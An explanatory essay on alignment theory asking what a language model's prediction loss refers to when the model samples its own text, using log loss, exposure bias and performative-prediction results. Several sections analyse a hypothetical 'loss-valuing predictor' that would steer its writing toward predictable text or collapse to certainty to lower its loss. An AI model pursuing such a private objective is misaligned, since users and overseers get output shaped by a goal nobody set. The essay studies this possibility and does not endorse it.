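# What a language model's prediction loss refers to when the model writes its own text

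## How a language model is trained and how it writes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Training begins with pretraining, in which the network repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous body of existing text, much of it from the web. A program compares the network's probabilities with the actual next word and adjusts the network slightly to make that word more probable next time. Prediction loss is the penalty in this comparison, and it rises as the probability given to the actual word falls.

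The same network can write text without being changed. A program draws a word at random according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Unlike in training, there is no correct answer to check the prediction against, because the next word is whatever the program draws. This difference matters in AI alignment, which studies what goals AI systems end up with and whether those goals suit the people who build and use them. Some researchers have wondered whether training for low prediction loss could produce a model whose goal is low prediction loss. If it did, we would need to know what the loss measures while the model is writing, and it isn't obvious that it measures anything.

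### Forecasts and log loss

Models read and write in tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. The tokens so far are the prefix, and the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token are its forecast, written $q$. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the example prefix "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four tokens. The forecast is 0.44 for *all*, 0.33 for *the*, 0.15 for *your* and 0.08 for *that*.

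Suppose the text in the training file goes on with *all*. The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on that token:

$$-\ln q(\textit{all}) = -\ln 0.44 \approx 0.821$$

The loss is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. If the next token in the file had been *that*, the same prediction would have had a loss of 2.526 nats. The loss is 0 when the model gives the correct token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. The loss at this step doesn't depend on how the model divided the remaining probability among the wrong tokens. Training averages the loss over many tokens and adjusts the weights, the network's internal numbers, to lower the average.

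The average loss can't reach zero, because people continue the same sentence in different ways. Suppose half of all writers follow a prefix with token A and half with token B, but a model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. Its loss is $-\ln 0.7 = 0.357$ when the next token is A and $-\ln 0.3 = 1.204$ when it is B, which averages to 0.780. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 would give the lowest possible average, 0.693. So 0.693 of the model's loss comes from the variety of human writing, and the remaining 0.087 comes from the error in its probabilities.

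The same split works for any forecast. If $p$ stands for the true probabilities of the next token, then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\left[-\ln q(w)\right]}_{\text{average log loss}} \;=\; \underbrace{H(p)}_{\text{entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}_{\text{excess loss}}$$

The entropy of $p$ is the average log loss $p$ would get as a forecast of its own outcomes. The excess loss, or Kullback-Leibler divergence of the forecast $q$ from the true distribution $p$, is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) uses only the excess loss, so a perfect forecaster scores zero at every step. This doesn't change training, because the entropy of the text doesn't depend on the model, so minimizing the excess loss also minimizes the total log loss.

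Both terms on the right contain $p$, but the training file holds only one draw from $p$ after each prefix, a single token from among the possible continuations. The averages emerge only over a great many such draws. The loss still counts as a measure of error because each draw comes from outside the model. A forecast's referent is whatever the forecast is scored against, and it determines what "accurate" means for that forecast. Without a referent, neither the entropy nor the excess has a value.

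### Teacher forcing and free-running generation

Teacher forcing is the standard name for training in which the prefix and the correct next token both come from existing text. In free-running generation, the model writes by drawing a token (the sample) from its forecast and adding it to the prefix for the next step. The example below shows one step of each, starting from the same five words.

| | Teacher forcing | Free-running generation |
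|---|---|---|
| Prefix | "So long and thanks for", from a file | "So long and thanks for", from a user |
| Forecast | *all* 0.44, *the* 0.33, *your* 0.15, *that* 0.08 | the same |
| Source of the next token | the file, which has *all* | a random draw, which happens to give *the* |
| Loss | $-\ln 0.44 = 0.821$ | none |
| Change to the weights | a small adjustment in favour of *all* | none |
| Next prefix | "So long and thanks for all" | "So long and thanks for the" |

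The last row of the teacher-forcing column would be the same even if the model had put nearly all its probability on *the*. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the training program ignores what the model predicted and continues with the correct history. During generation the program has no correct history, so *the* stays in the text and every later prediction depends on it.

The program also doesn't have to sample from the model's exact probabilities. Operators commonly set a "temperature" that sharpens or flattens them before the draw. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of *all* from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. The network's scores are the same in each case, because the surrounding program applies the temperature after the network has computed them.

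We can still compute $-\ln 0.33 = 1.109$ for the sampled token *the*. Software can report numbers like this, and they are useful for tracking how improbable the sampled tokens were. But they don't measure error, because nothing has established that *the* was right, and a model could lower them just by assigning higher probability to whatever it was about to write.

The formal definitions show the same asymmetry. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, complain that critics of language models run the two procedures together, and they define each separately. They write $r_i$ for the $i$-th token of the true response and $\hat r_i$ for the token the model outputs. Teacher forcing looks for weights that maximize the expected value of

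$$\sum_i \log \mathrm{LM}(\hat r_i = r_i;\; p, r_{<i})$$

where $p$ is now their symbol for the opening text and $r_{<i}$ for the earlier tokens of the true response. Generation just samples each $\hat r_i$ from $\mathrm{LM}(\hat r_i;\; p, \hat r_{<i})$. The unhatted $r$ has dropped out, both as part of the input and as the thing to match.

(Pretraining isn't the whole of training. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, scores a good deal of text that the model itself wrote. There the standard is typically a person's preference or a grader's score, which is a different kind of answer from a next token in a file.)

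### One token in three roles

In the teacher-forcing step, the token *all* is the token in the file, the token an author wrote (Douglas Adams or somebody quoting him), and the token that extends the prefix for the next forecast. Nobody designing a training run has to say which of these the model is predicting, because a forecast that does well on one does equally well on the others.

Even in training, the file doesn't always match what the author wrote. A scanning error in an old book puts a token in the file that no author wrote, and the loss is computed on the token in the file. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares the whole process that turns the world into training data, including the internet, scraping, filtering and splitting into tokens, to a camera whose output the model learns to predict. But these mismatches are small, and the same token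 nearly always fills all three roles.

In training, the same token extends the prefix, comes next in the file, and is what the author wrote next. In generation, these roles can separate. The sampled token *the* extends the prefix, but no file contains this text. The user who typed the five words may have had a continuation in mind, such as "all the fish" or "the flowers", or may have had none. One can still ask what a file would have contained if this text had appeared in the training data, or what a human author would have written next. Those questions are about texts that don't exist, and their answers can differ from each other and from the sample. Training didn't require the model to distinguish the roles, and whether the model still ends up predicting one of them in particular is a separate question.

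During training, the correct token is fixed before the model predicts it, and the model's output can't change it. The output affects the loss only through the probability it gives that token. The model's internal computation can also affect the loss on later tokens. In a transformer, the usual architecture, later positions in a passage can use intermediate results from earlier ones, so training may favour using some computation at one token to help predict tokens further on. Because teacher forcing doesn't sample from the model's predictions, training gives the model no direct reward for steering a text towards passages that are easy to predict. It also applies no direct pressure against habits that appear only when the model reads its own output, such as getting stuck in a loop.

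This claim about incentives during pretraining is fairly secure, but it doesn't strictly limit what the finished network computes. A network could in principle come to select its samples for their effects, even though nothing in pretraining rewarded that.

### Unfamiliar prefixes and missing answers

In machine learning, exposure bias is the mismatch between the prefixes a model sees in training, which come from existing text, and the prefixes it sees in generation, which increasingly consist of its own output. Researchers worry that one odd token makes the prefix slightly unfamiliar, which makes another odd token more likely, and so on. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) attributes the problem to how training supplies inputs. However wrong a prediction was, the next input is the true token, so errors in training don't affect later inputs. Bachmann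 and Nagarajan give the familiar calculation that an error rate of 1% per token leads to a more than 86% chance of at least one error within 200 tokens. Researchers have disagreed for years about how much damage exposure bias does in practice.

Exposure bias is a problem with the input. The absence of a referent is a problem with the target, and the attempts to measure exposure bias show how separate the two are. Arora and colleagues had GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, continue 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each, up to a length of 512 tokens. They wanted to know how bad its forecasts became as it read more and more of its own writing. To find out they needed true probabilities for the next token after a prefix that no human had written, and no file could supply them. So they brought in a second network, a version of GPT-2 with further training on Wikipedia text, and treated its forecasts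 $o$ as the truth. Their measure of error at each step is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{prefix}\sim q,\;\, w\sim o}\left[\ln \frac{o(w\mid \text{prefix})}{q(w\mid \text{prefix})}\right]$$

with the prefix from the model under test and the next token from the stand-in. By this measure the total error grew almost with the square of the length. Ordinary sampling produced about 39% more error than the model would have made with no accumulation, and always taking the most probable token produced about 61% more. How far to trust the exact percentages depends on how good a judge the second GPT-2 was of text unlike its own training data, which is hard to know.

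Work on current models uses the same method. *DistillLens* (2026), on training a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", takes prefixes from the student and next tokens from the teacher. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) finds exposure bias in a student with 4 billion parameters that learned from much larger reasoning models. It also reports that the student was consistently more confident than the teacher in the tokens the student had written. Calling this overconfidence is fair only if the teacher's probabilities are the standard, and the experimenters chose that standard when they designed the comparison.

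Unfamiliar prefixes and the lack of a true next token are separate problems, and either can occur without the other. When a model reads an unpublished document in a dialect it has hardly seen, the prefixes are unfamiliar, but the document still contains a true next token for every forecast. Conversely, a model whose forecasts matched human writing exactly after every possible prefix, including prefixes it wrote itself, would have no exposure bias, and its output would be statistically indistinguishable from human text. Its forecasts would still have no true next token to match when it wrote its own text, so better training can reduce exposure bias but can't solve the second problem.

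### A model that wants low loss

The lack of a correct next token during generation is harmless if the model only produces forecasts, but it's a puzzle for a loss-valuing predictor, meaning a hypothetical model that wants low prediction loss for its own sake. Training adjusts every pretrained model's weights to lower the loss, but the resulting network might forecast very well without representing the loss anywhere or preferring one value of it to another. A loss-valuing predictor would choose its outputs for their expected effect on the loss. The two kinds of model could be impossible to tell apart on training text, since both would forecast accurately. When generating text, though, the loss-valuing predictor needs something to measure its loss against, and the procedure doesn't provide it.

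No one has shown that such a model exists. Hubinger and colleagues list "an agent minimizing its cross-entropy loss" (that is, its average log loss) as one of nine ways a language model might work internally. The online essay *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues, while admitting uncertainty, that a sufficiently general predictor would tend to use its abilities to pursue accuracy. A commenter on the essay doubts that training would ever produce such a predictor, because a half-formed planner would sometimes give up accuracy now for an advantage later, and training would weaken it each time it did.

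## What accuracy means when the model's own sample is the answer

During generation, the loss could most simply refer to the token the program samples. That token does come next, and there is no other token to use, so a predictor that values low loss might well count it as the correct answer. But because the token is sampled from the forecast itself, the forecast cannot be wrong.

Suppose a weather forecaster controls the weather with a wheel. She announces a 70% chance of rain, paints 70% of the wheel blue and spins it, and it rains if the wheel stops on blue. Over many such days, it rains about 70% of the time. Her record would be just as good if she had announced 20% and painted the wheel to match.

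### The argument in premises

1. Accuracy can rank forecasts only if the outcome doesn't depend on the forecast.
2. During generation, a program draws the next token from the model's forecast.
3. No other next token exists.
4. So accuracy can't rank forecasts during generation.

Premise 1 is stronger than it needs to be. A forecast can change its outcome and still be wrong. For example, a newspaper might announce a 30% chance of a bank run, and frightened depositors might then raise the chance to 60%. Researchers call a forecast a fixed point if it is correct once its effect on the outcome is counted. The newspaper's 30% isn't a fixed point, so we can call it inaccurate even though it influenced the outcome. The argument can therefore use a weaker premise, that accuracy can rank forecasts only if some of them aren't fixed points. Every forecast is a fixed point when the program samples from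 it, so the conclusion still follows.

Premise 2 is about the software, and it holds when the program samples from the model's exact probabilities. Many operators don't sample this way, and the last part of this discussion covers those cases.

Premise 3 is the easiest to dispute. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) uses the same sampling loop in a setting where the premise is false. A news site has shown a new article to a few readers and wants to know how engaging it would be if shown widely. A sequence model generates the remaining readers' responses one at a time, with each response added to the input for the next, and the site averages the real and generated responses. Repeating this many times gives a spread of averages, which measures how uncertain the site should still be. The generated responses stand in for real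 ones that the site could collect. A model that generated too many clicks would be wrong, and the guarantee that Cai and colleagues prove holds only if the model has the correct distribution. So writing from its own samples removes the referent of a model's loss only when nothing outside the model will supply the missing outcome.

One can also dispute premise 3 for ordinary text by holding that the forecast was about something other than the sample, such as what a human author would have written. The argument doesn't rule out this choice of referent, so its conclusion applies only to a predictor whose own sample counts as the answer.

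Hubinger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument, under the heading "Model predicts itself". A model might come to believe it is predicting its own output, either because it recognizes the text in its prefix as its own or because it infers that it is a likely author. Ordinary sampling makes this more likely because it keeps feeding the model its own tokens. They write that for such a model "essentially any output is a valid prediction", and that it becomes very hard to guarantee anything about what the model will do.

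Whether a model would detect that it wrote a text depends on whether it is better at producing realistic text or at distinguishing its own text from real text. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that distinguishing them is easier, because some things are much easier to check than to produce. For example, multiplying two proposed factors of RSA-2048, a very large number, is quick, but finding the factors is extraordinarily hard. A model could therefore write a document that claims to contain the factors and then detect that the document is fake. Hubinger and colleagues would like the model to treat every prefix as if it came from the internet, regardless of its actual source, but they are unsure whether training produces this habit. They also expect that developers will have to fix the problem for commercial reasons, since a model that only predicts its own next output is useless for almost everything.

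Their claim is about what a model believes, whereas premises 2 and 3 describe the sampling procedure and would be true even of a model with no beliefs. But a loss-valuing predictor would act on the argument's conclusion only if it believed its forecasts were about its own samples.

### One forecast, two referents

The split of the average loss into entropy and excess loss makes this precise. If the model's own samples are the outcomes, the true distribution $p$ is the forecast $q$, and so

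$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\left[-\ln q(w)\right] \;=\; H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q) \;=\; H(q)$$

The excess loss is zero for any $q$, so the loss equals the forecast's entropy. The table compares this with the earlier example, in which human writers split evenly between token A and token B. All losses are in nats.

| Forecast for A / B | Average loss on human writers | Excess | Average loss on own samples | Excess |
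|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.780 | 0.087 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 2.308 | 1.614 | 0.056 | 0 |

The 0.99/0.01 forecast predicts human writers very badly. It has the lowest loss in the table when scored on its own samples, but it is exactly as accurate on them as the other two forecasts are on theirs. About one sample in a hundred will be token B, with a loss of 4.605 nats, and even that isn't a mistake, because the forecast gave B a one in a hundred chance.

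During generation, being accurate and having low loss are therefore different goals. Accuracy means low excess loss, which is zero for every forecast, so this goal gives the model no reason to choose one forecast over another. The goal of low total loss favors forecasts that are as certain as possible. In pretraining the two goals coincide because the text determines the entropy, but when the model is scored on its own samples, its forecasts determine it. "A model that wants low prediction loss" could mean a model with either goal, and good performance on training text fits both equally well.

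Even the second goal leaves almost everything about the text open, because a model can reach low loss on its own samples by being certain of any text. After the prefix "So long and thanks for", the toy forecast over *all*, *the*, *your* and *that* has an entropy of 1.214 nats. Putting a probability of 1 on any one of the four tokens brings the loss to zero. A model that is completely certain of each token it writes has a total loss of zero, whether it writes "the the the" forever or recites *Hamlet*.

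### Two ways to take the gradient

If a model's own samples were the training targets, the direction in which training would push the model would depend on a detail of the calculation.

Suppose a program treats each sample as if it had come from a file and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. The gradient, written $\nabla$, is the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. Averaged over the model's own draws, the gradient of the log probability is

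$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\left[\nabla \ln q(w)\right] \;=\; \sum_w q(w)\,\frac{\nabla q(w)}{q(w)} \;=\; \nabla \sum_w q(w) \;=\; \nabla 1 \;=\; 0$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the average update from training on the model's own samples is zero. With only two tokens, A and B, the log-odds $\ln(q_A/q_B)$ determine the forecast. If the model starts at 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, drawing A raises the log-odds by 0.3 times the step size, and drawing B lowers them by 0.7 times the step size. The model draws A 70% of the time, so the changes average to zero ($0.7 \times 0.3 - 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0$). Each draw still changes the weights, and the changes cancel only on average.

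This calculation leaves out one effect of changing the weights, which is that it changes the tokens the program will draw. If we include that effect, the quantity to minimize is the entropy itself, and its gradient usually isn't zero:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\left[-\ln q(w)\right] \;=\; \nabla H(q) \;=\; -\sum_w \nabla q(w)\,\ln q(w)$$

When the model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, the loss falls by about 0.178 nats per unit increase in the log-odds of A, so minimizing it pushes the model towards certainty about A. When the probabilities are reversed, the push towards B is equally strong. At exactly 0.5/0.5 there is no push, but any small tilt towards A or B grows.

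Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) draw the same distinction for forecasts in general in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. The gradient can be taken inside the average over outcomes, which treats the distribution of outcomes as constant, or outside it, which also includes the forecast's effect on that distribution. They prove that the gradient taken inside is a matrix multiplied by the gap between the outcome probabilities and the forecast, so it is zero at any fixed point, where the two are equal. When the outcome is sampled from the forecast itself, every forecast is a fixed point, so this gradient is zero everywhere, which matches the direct calculation.

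Pretraining uses neither calculation. A program can't directly differentiate through a random draw, so a developer who wanted the outside version would typically use reinforcement learning, with each sampled token's log probability as its reward. Some experiments reward a model's own confidence in much this way.

### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

These two gradients correspond to two standards for judging forecasts that influence their own outcomes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, define both. Let $D(q)$ be the distribution of outcomes that results from using forecast $q$, and let

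$$\mathrm{DPR}(q, q') \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{w\sim D(q)}\left[\,\text{loss of } q' \text{ on } w\,\right]$$

be the average loss of a forecast $q'$ on the outcomes that $q$ brings about. (They define this for the parameters of a model, but the forecast itself can play that part here.) A forecast $q$ is performatively stable if no other $q'$ does better on the outcomes $q$ brings about. It is performatively optimal if $\mathrm{DPR}(q,q)$ is as low as possible, with each forecast judged on the outcomes it causes itself.

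"Performative Prediction" illustrates the difference between a stable forecast and an optimal one with a biased coin. In simplified form, the forecast for heads is $\tfrac12 + \theta$ and the true chance of heads is $\tfrac12 + \mu + \varepsilon\theta$, where $\mu$ is the coin's own bias and $\varepsilon$ is how strongly the forecast affects the toss. With squared error as the loss, the stable forecast is at $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal forecast is at $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. If $\mu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the stable forecast is 64.3%, and heads then comes up 64.3% of the time. The optimal forecast is 75%, although heads then comes up only 67.5% of the time. Its average squared error is still lower, 0.2250 compared with 0.2296, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

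Perdomo and colleagues have cases like loans, traffic and share prices in mind. The application to generated text here is not their result, but it takes only a substitution into their definitions. A coin that behaves like a sampled token has no bias of its own, and the forecast alone sets its odds, so $\mu = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 1$. They assume the forecast has a much weaker effect, and their formula for the optimum doesn't apply here. The condition for stability becomes $\theta = \theta$, which every forecast meets. The average squared error becomes $\tfrac14 - \theta^2$, which is highest for an even forecast and zero for a forecast that is certain of heads or of tails.

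The same thing happens with log loss and any number of tokens. Setting $D(q) = q$ gives

$$\mathrm{DPR}(q,q') = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q'), \qquad \mathrm{DPR}(q,q) = H(q)$$

The left expression is lowest at $q' = q$, so every forecast is stable. The right expression is zero only when $q$ puts all its probability on one token, so only deterministic forecasts are optimal.

In many settings the two standards roughly agree. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together if the loss function is well behaved and small changes to the model have limited effects on the outcomes. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable solutions can also be far from optimal. Self-generated text is about as extreme a case as possible, because the even forecast is as stable as any other even though it has the highest possible loss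 on its own samples.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) calls a predictor stable if the data it brings about can't show that it is suboptimal, and asks whether such predictors are worth having. Most forecasts about a coin or a bank loan would fail this test, so passing it is at least some achievement there, but it is no achievement for a model judged on its own samples.

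Replacing log loss with another strictly proper scoring rule wouldn't remove the preference for certainty. A forecaster maximizes such a score only by reporting her true probabilities, provided the report can't affect the outcome. Log loss with its sign reversed is one example, and the quadratic score is another. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a forecaster has several fixed points to choose from, the best-scoring ones are always extreme points of the set, meaning that they aren't mixtures of other fixed points. Under sampling, every possible forecast is a fixed point, and the extreme points are exactly the deterministic forecasts, so the best-scoring forecasts are deterministic.

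Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under fairly mild assumptions, an optimal forecast that gives every outcome some probability is almost never a fixed point. A forecaster who wants the best score must therefore usually misreport, as with the 75% forecast for the coin. A model scored on its own samples never faces this conflict between scoring well and forecasting accurately, and it could lower its loss to zero while making only forecasts that come true.

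The behavior of a loss-valuing predictor therefore depends on how it reasons about its influence on the next token. Suppose it treats the next token's distribution as given and picks the best forecast for it. If it expects to write A with a probability of 0.7, its best forecast is 0.7, and making that forecast makes the expectation correct. It would keep making the forecasts it learned in pretraining, and its writing would look exactly like that of a model with no goal. A predictor that took its influence into account and wanted low total loss would become more certain. Pretraining doesn't directly reward either way of reasoning, because its targets are fixed.

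### More than one token

So far we have considered the loss on each token separately. A predictor that optimizes its loss over a whole passage can also lower it by writing text that makes later tokens easy to predict.

Suppose a model can open with A, "Monday, Tuesday," or with B, "The coin came up". For simplicity, treat each opening as a single token. After A, the model writes "Wednesday" with a probability of 1. After B, it writes "heads" or "tails" with a probability of 0.5 each. If $a$ is the probability of opening with A, the expected total loss on its own samples is

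$$h(a) \;+\; (1-a)\times 0.693$$

where $h(a)$ is the entropy of the choice of opening. Choosing between the openings at random costs $0.693 + 0.347 = 1.040$ nats. Always opening with B costs 0.693, and always opening with A costs nothing.

Minimizing only the loss on the current token does not favor always opening with A over always opening with B, since both make the first token certain. Minimizing the loss summed over the passage favors A. Hubinger and colleagues call a predictor myopic if it makes each output the best prediction available without choosing early outputs to make later ones easier, and they include this property in their idea of a pure predictor. Steering toward A also requires the predictor to minimize total loss rather than excess loss. Excess loss is zero at every token of every passage, so its sum is the same for both openings.

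The example assumes that the model's later forecasts are fixed. If the model could set them all freely, it could open with B and then predict "heads" with certainty, and the two openings would tie again. It would then have no need to steer towards predictable text. Steering makes sense for a model whose later forecasts mostly follow the habits of human writing and that can shift its probabilities at only a few points.

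A predictor's best strategy also depends on whether it minimizes its total or average loss. The total never falls as the text gets longer, so a predictor that minimizes the total has a reason to stop early. One that minimizes the average can lower it by adding predictable tokens after an uncertain one. For example, a fair coin flip followed by nine tokens that are certain has a total loss of 0.693 nats, but an average of only 0.069 per token. Pretraining doesn't distinguish these goals either, because the model doesn't control the length of the training text.

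A model can also be uncertain at the start of a passage and certain about the rest. Cai and colleagues compare a fair coin with a coin that always lands on the same side, but nobody knows which side until the first toss. The forecast for the first toss is 50% for both coins. Over ten tosses, however, the fair coin has an entropy of 6.93 nats and the other coin has 0.693, all of it in the first toss. A model could behave like the second coin by making one random choice at the start and then following a fixed script. Its responses would differ from one another, but it would have very little loss on each.

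Some real models write text that they can predict easily. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared pretrained versions of Llama 2 and OLMo, two families of openly released models, with versions trained further by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses people prefer. On text each model had written itself, the average probability of the top token was nearly 0.9 for the RLHF models and well below 0.7 for the pretrained ones. This difference remained when the experimenters adjusted the sampling to make the two kinds of output about equally varied. On text by humans, the RLHF models were, by one measure, slightly less certain than the pretrained ones. The RLHF models' responses to the same prompt also shared long passages, word for word and in the same order, while the pretrained Llama 2's responses did not.

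Li and colleagues suggest that predicting its own text well helps a model write long pieces, since it can plan ahead only if it can predict what it will do later. RLHF rewarded these models for responses people liked, not for low loss on their own text, so the low loss could easily be a by-product. Repetitive output does not prove that a model prefers low loss.

### When the program doesn't sample from the exact forecast

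Most of those experiments altered the models' forecasts before sampling text from them. Li and colleagues used nucleus sampling, in which a program keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a set level, usually 0.9 here, and discards the rest. Changing the temperature is another common adjustment. Either adjustment makes premise 2 false, so accuracy regains some of its meaning.

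At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. A forecast of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B becomes 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to 0.845 and 0.155. A now comes up 84.5% of the time, but the model forecast it with a probability of 0.7, so the forecast has an excess loss of 0.057 nats.

Changing the model's forecast to 0.845 might seem to make it accurate about its own sampler. But the program squares the new forecast too, so A now comes up 96.7% of the time. Correcting again gives 99.9%. Each correction doubles the log-odds, so the forecast approaches certainty even though the corrections are meant only to make the next-token forecast accurate, not to lower entropy.

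The temperature alone determines which way the forecast moves, so this result doesn't show that accuracy can guide a model while it writes. At a temperature of 2, the program takes square roots instead of squares, and each correction halves the log-odds. With A, B and human writing unchanged, the same model starting from 0.7 moves to 0.604, then 0.553, then 0.526, and approaches an even forecast.

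At both temperatures the fixed points for two tokens are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the temperature determines which of them attract nearby forecasts. Under the general condition given by Oesterheld and colleagues, repeated correction settles at a fixed point if a small change in the forecast there produces a smaller change in the outcome probabilities. At the even forecast, the ratio of the second change to the first is 1 divided by the temperature. With a temperature of 0.5 the ratio is 2, and a forecast of 0.51 reaches 0.994 after seven corrections. With a temperature of 2 the ratio is 0.5, and slightly uneven forecasts move back toward even. With a temperature of 1 the ratio is 1 at every forecast, and correction leaves the forecast unchanged.

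With more tokens to choose from, a forecast matches its sampler at a temperature other than 1 only if it divides its probability equally among some set of tokens and gives the others zero probability. The toy vocabulary of four tokens has 15 such forecasts, all perfectly accurate. Total loss is lowest for the four that put all their probability on a single token.

Nucleus sampling restores less. At a level of 0.9, the program keeps *all*, *the* and *your* from the toy forecast, whose probabilities add up to 0.92, and drops *that*. The model gave *that* a probability of 0.08, but it never appears, so the excess loss is $-\ln 0.92 = 0.083$ nats. If the model corrects its forecast to 0.478, 0.359 and 0.163, the program needs all three tokens to reach 0.9 and drops nothing. The correction is complete after one step, and any other forecast from which the program drops nothing would have been equally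 accurate.

So accuracy can rank forecasts only if the program alters the model's probabilities before sampling, and accuracy then ranks them by how well they anticipate the alteration. A model would have trouble anticipating it, because the model could only guess the program's settings from the text it has written so far, unless the prompt includes them.

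## Why training does not settle what the model is predicting

A predictor that counts its own sample as the correct answer can't use accuracy to choose what to write. But a model trained on human text might count something else as correct, such as the token a human author would have written next. Pretraining doesn't settle which, even though every forecast there has a definite token in the file to match. The training program only compares the model's probabilities with that token, so two forecasting rules that give the same probabilities throughout the training text have the same loss there, however differently they would behave elsewhere.

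### Five rules and one sentence

Suppose the prefix "The capital of Australia is" appears in many training files. In 90% of them the next token is *Canberra*, and in the other 10% it is *Sydney*, a common mistake. The table compares five rules, first on a single file that continues with *Canberra* and then on average over all the files. The percentages are invented, and the losses are in nats.

| What the rule predicts | Forecast for *Canberra* / *Sydney* | Loss when the file has *Canberra* | Average loss |
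|---|---|---|---|
| The next token in the file | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| What a human author would write next | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| What the data-collection process would gather next | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| What the source of this text will produce next, even if the source is the model | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| The true answer | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.470 |

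Four of the rules give identical forecasts on training text, so training text can't distinguish them. The rule about the text's source is one of the four because every training file has a source other than the model, usually a person, and the rule predicts what that source wrote. When the model is writing, it becomes the source, so the same rule predicts the model's own output.

The rule that predicts the true answer does better than the others on the accurate sentence but worse over all the files, because it gives *Sydney* too little probability. Adding fiction would make it do even worse, since a novel can put the capital anywhere. Training therefore rejects this rule, but it does not reject a modified version that predicts the truth where the text is accurate and the usual errors where it isn't. If the modified rule assigns a 90% chance to the page being accurate, its forecast is 0.90/0.10,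 like the others. Its forecast would differ from theirs on, for example, a reliable encyclopedia's entry about a question that no human author has answered correctly, but the rule could help there only if the model had the correct answer.

The training text also contains small differences between what the author wrote and what the file says, such as scanning errors. But a model that predicts authors can also learn how scanners alter their words. In general, a rule that fails somewhere in the training text can be made to fit by adding an exception. Exceptions make a rule more complicated, and training may favor simpler rules. Such a preference would be an inductive bias, meaning that it comes from the network's design and the training method rather than the data. Training therefore produces one particular network, which will do something definite with every prefix, but we can't work out what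 it will do from the loss alone.

People also confuse text with truth when they interpret a finished model's probabilities. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) distinguishes between probabilities over how a text continues, what a model should answer, and what is true. Suppose a model is 70% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia. If its task is to give its best answer, it should answer *Canberra* every time. Its probability of writing the word would then be 1, even though its confidence in the answer is still 0.7. Pretraining scores only predictions of how text continues, but post-training also scores answers, so it gives further evidence about what a model is predicting.

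### Whether the forecast counts its own influence

The rules in the table differ in what the model forecasts. Two models could forecast the same thing and still differ in whether they account for the effects of their own forecasts.

Suppose a model forecasts a fall in the stock market, and traders read the forecast. If the model gives the fall a probability $f$, its actual probability is $0.2 + kf$, where $k$ measures how strongly the forecast influences the traders. A model that ignores its influence predicts 0.2. A model that allows for it looks for a fixed point, which means solving

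$$f = 0.2 + kf, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f = \frac{0.2}{1-k}$$

If $k$ is 0.5, this gives 0.4. But the training text was complete before the model read it, so $k$ is always 0 in training and both models predict 0.2.

Hubinger and colleagues point out that historical text contains no cases where the model's prediction changed the outcome, and none where it should have but didn't. Training on this text therefore doesn't reward the model for either taking its influence into account or ignoring it. The nearest thing to an exception is text that a close predecessor of the model influenced. Training text also includes people working out how others will react to their forecasts, so a model could learn this kind of reasoning without ever having had reason to apply it to itself. If a model never takes its own influence on outcomes into account, Hubinger and colleagues call this "consequence-blindness",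 and they can't say whether ordinary training would favor it.

### When the model wrote the prefix

During generation, a model may recognize its own writing in the prefix. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways it could generalize from training to this case. It could predict what would come next if the text had appeared on the internet, regardless of who wrote it. Or it could predict its own next output, since it wrote the text so far.

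Suppose the model has just added "the" to "So long and thanks for". If it is predicting how people on the internet would continue the phrase, *memories* is a better forecast than *carburetor*. If it is predicting its own next word, either forecast would be correct, because the model would write whichever word it predicted. Pretraining did not distinguish between these two kinds of prediction, because none of its prefixes were written by the model being trained.

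A similar ambiguity arises with text that users write. Given "Write a poem about autumn", a model might predict the poem or further instructions, such as "It should rhyme and mention geese." Hubinger and colleagues think it is at least plausible that in both situations a model would learn to predict how the text would continue on the internet, but they think this depends on inductive bias.

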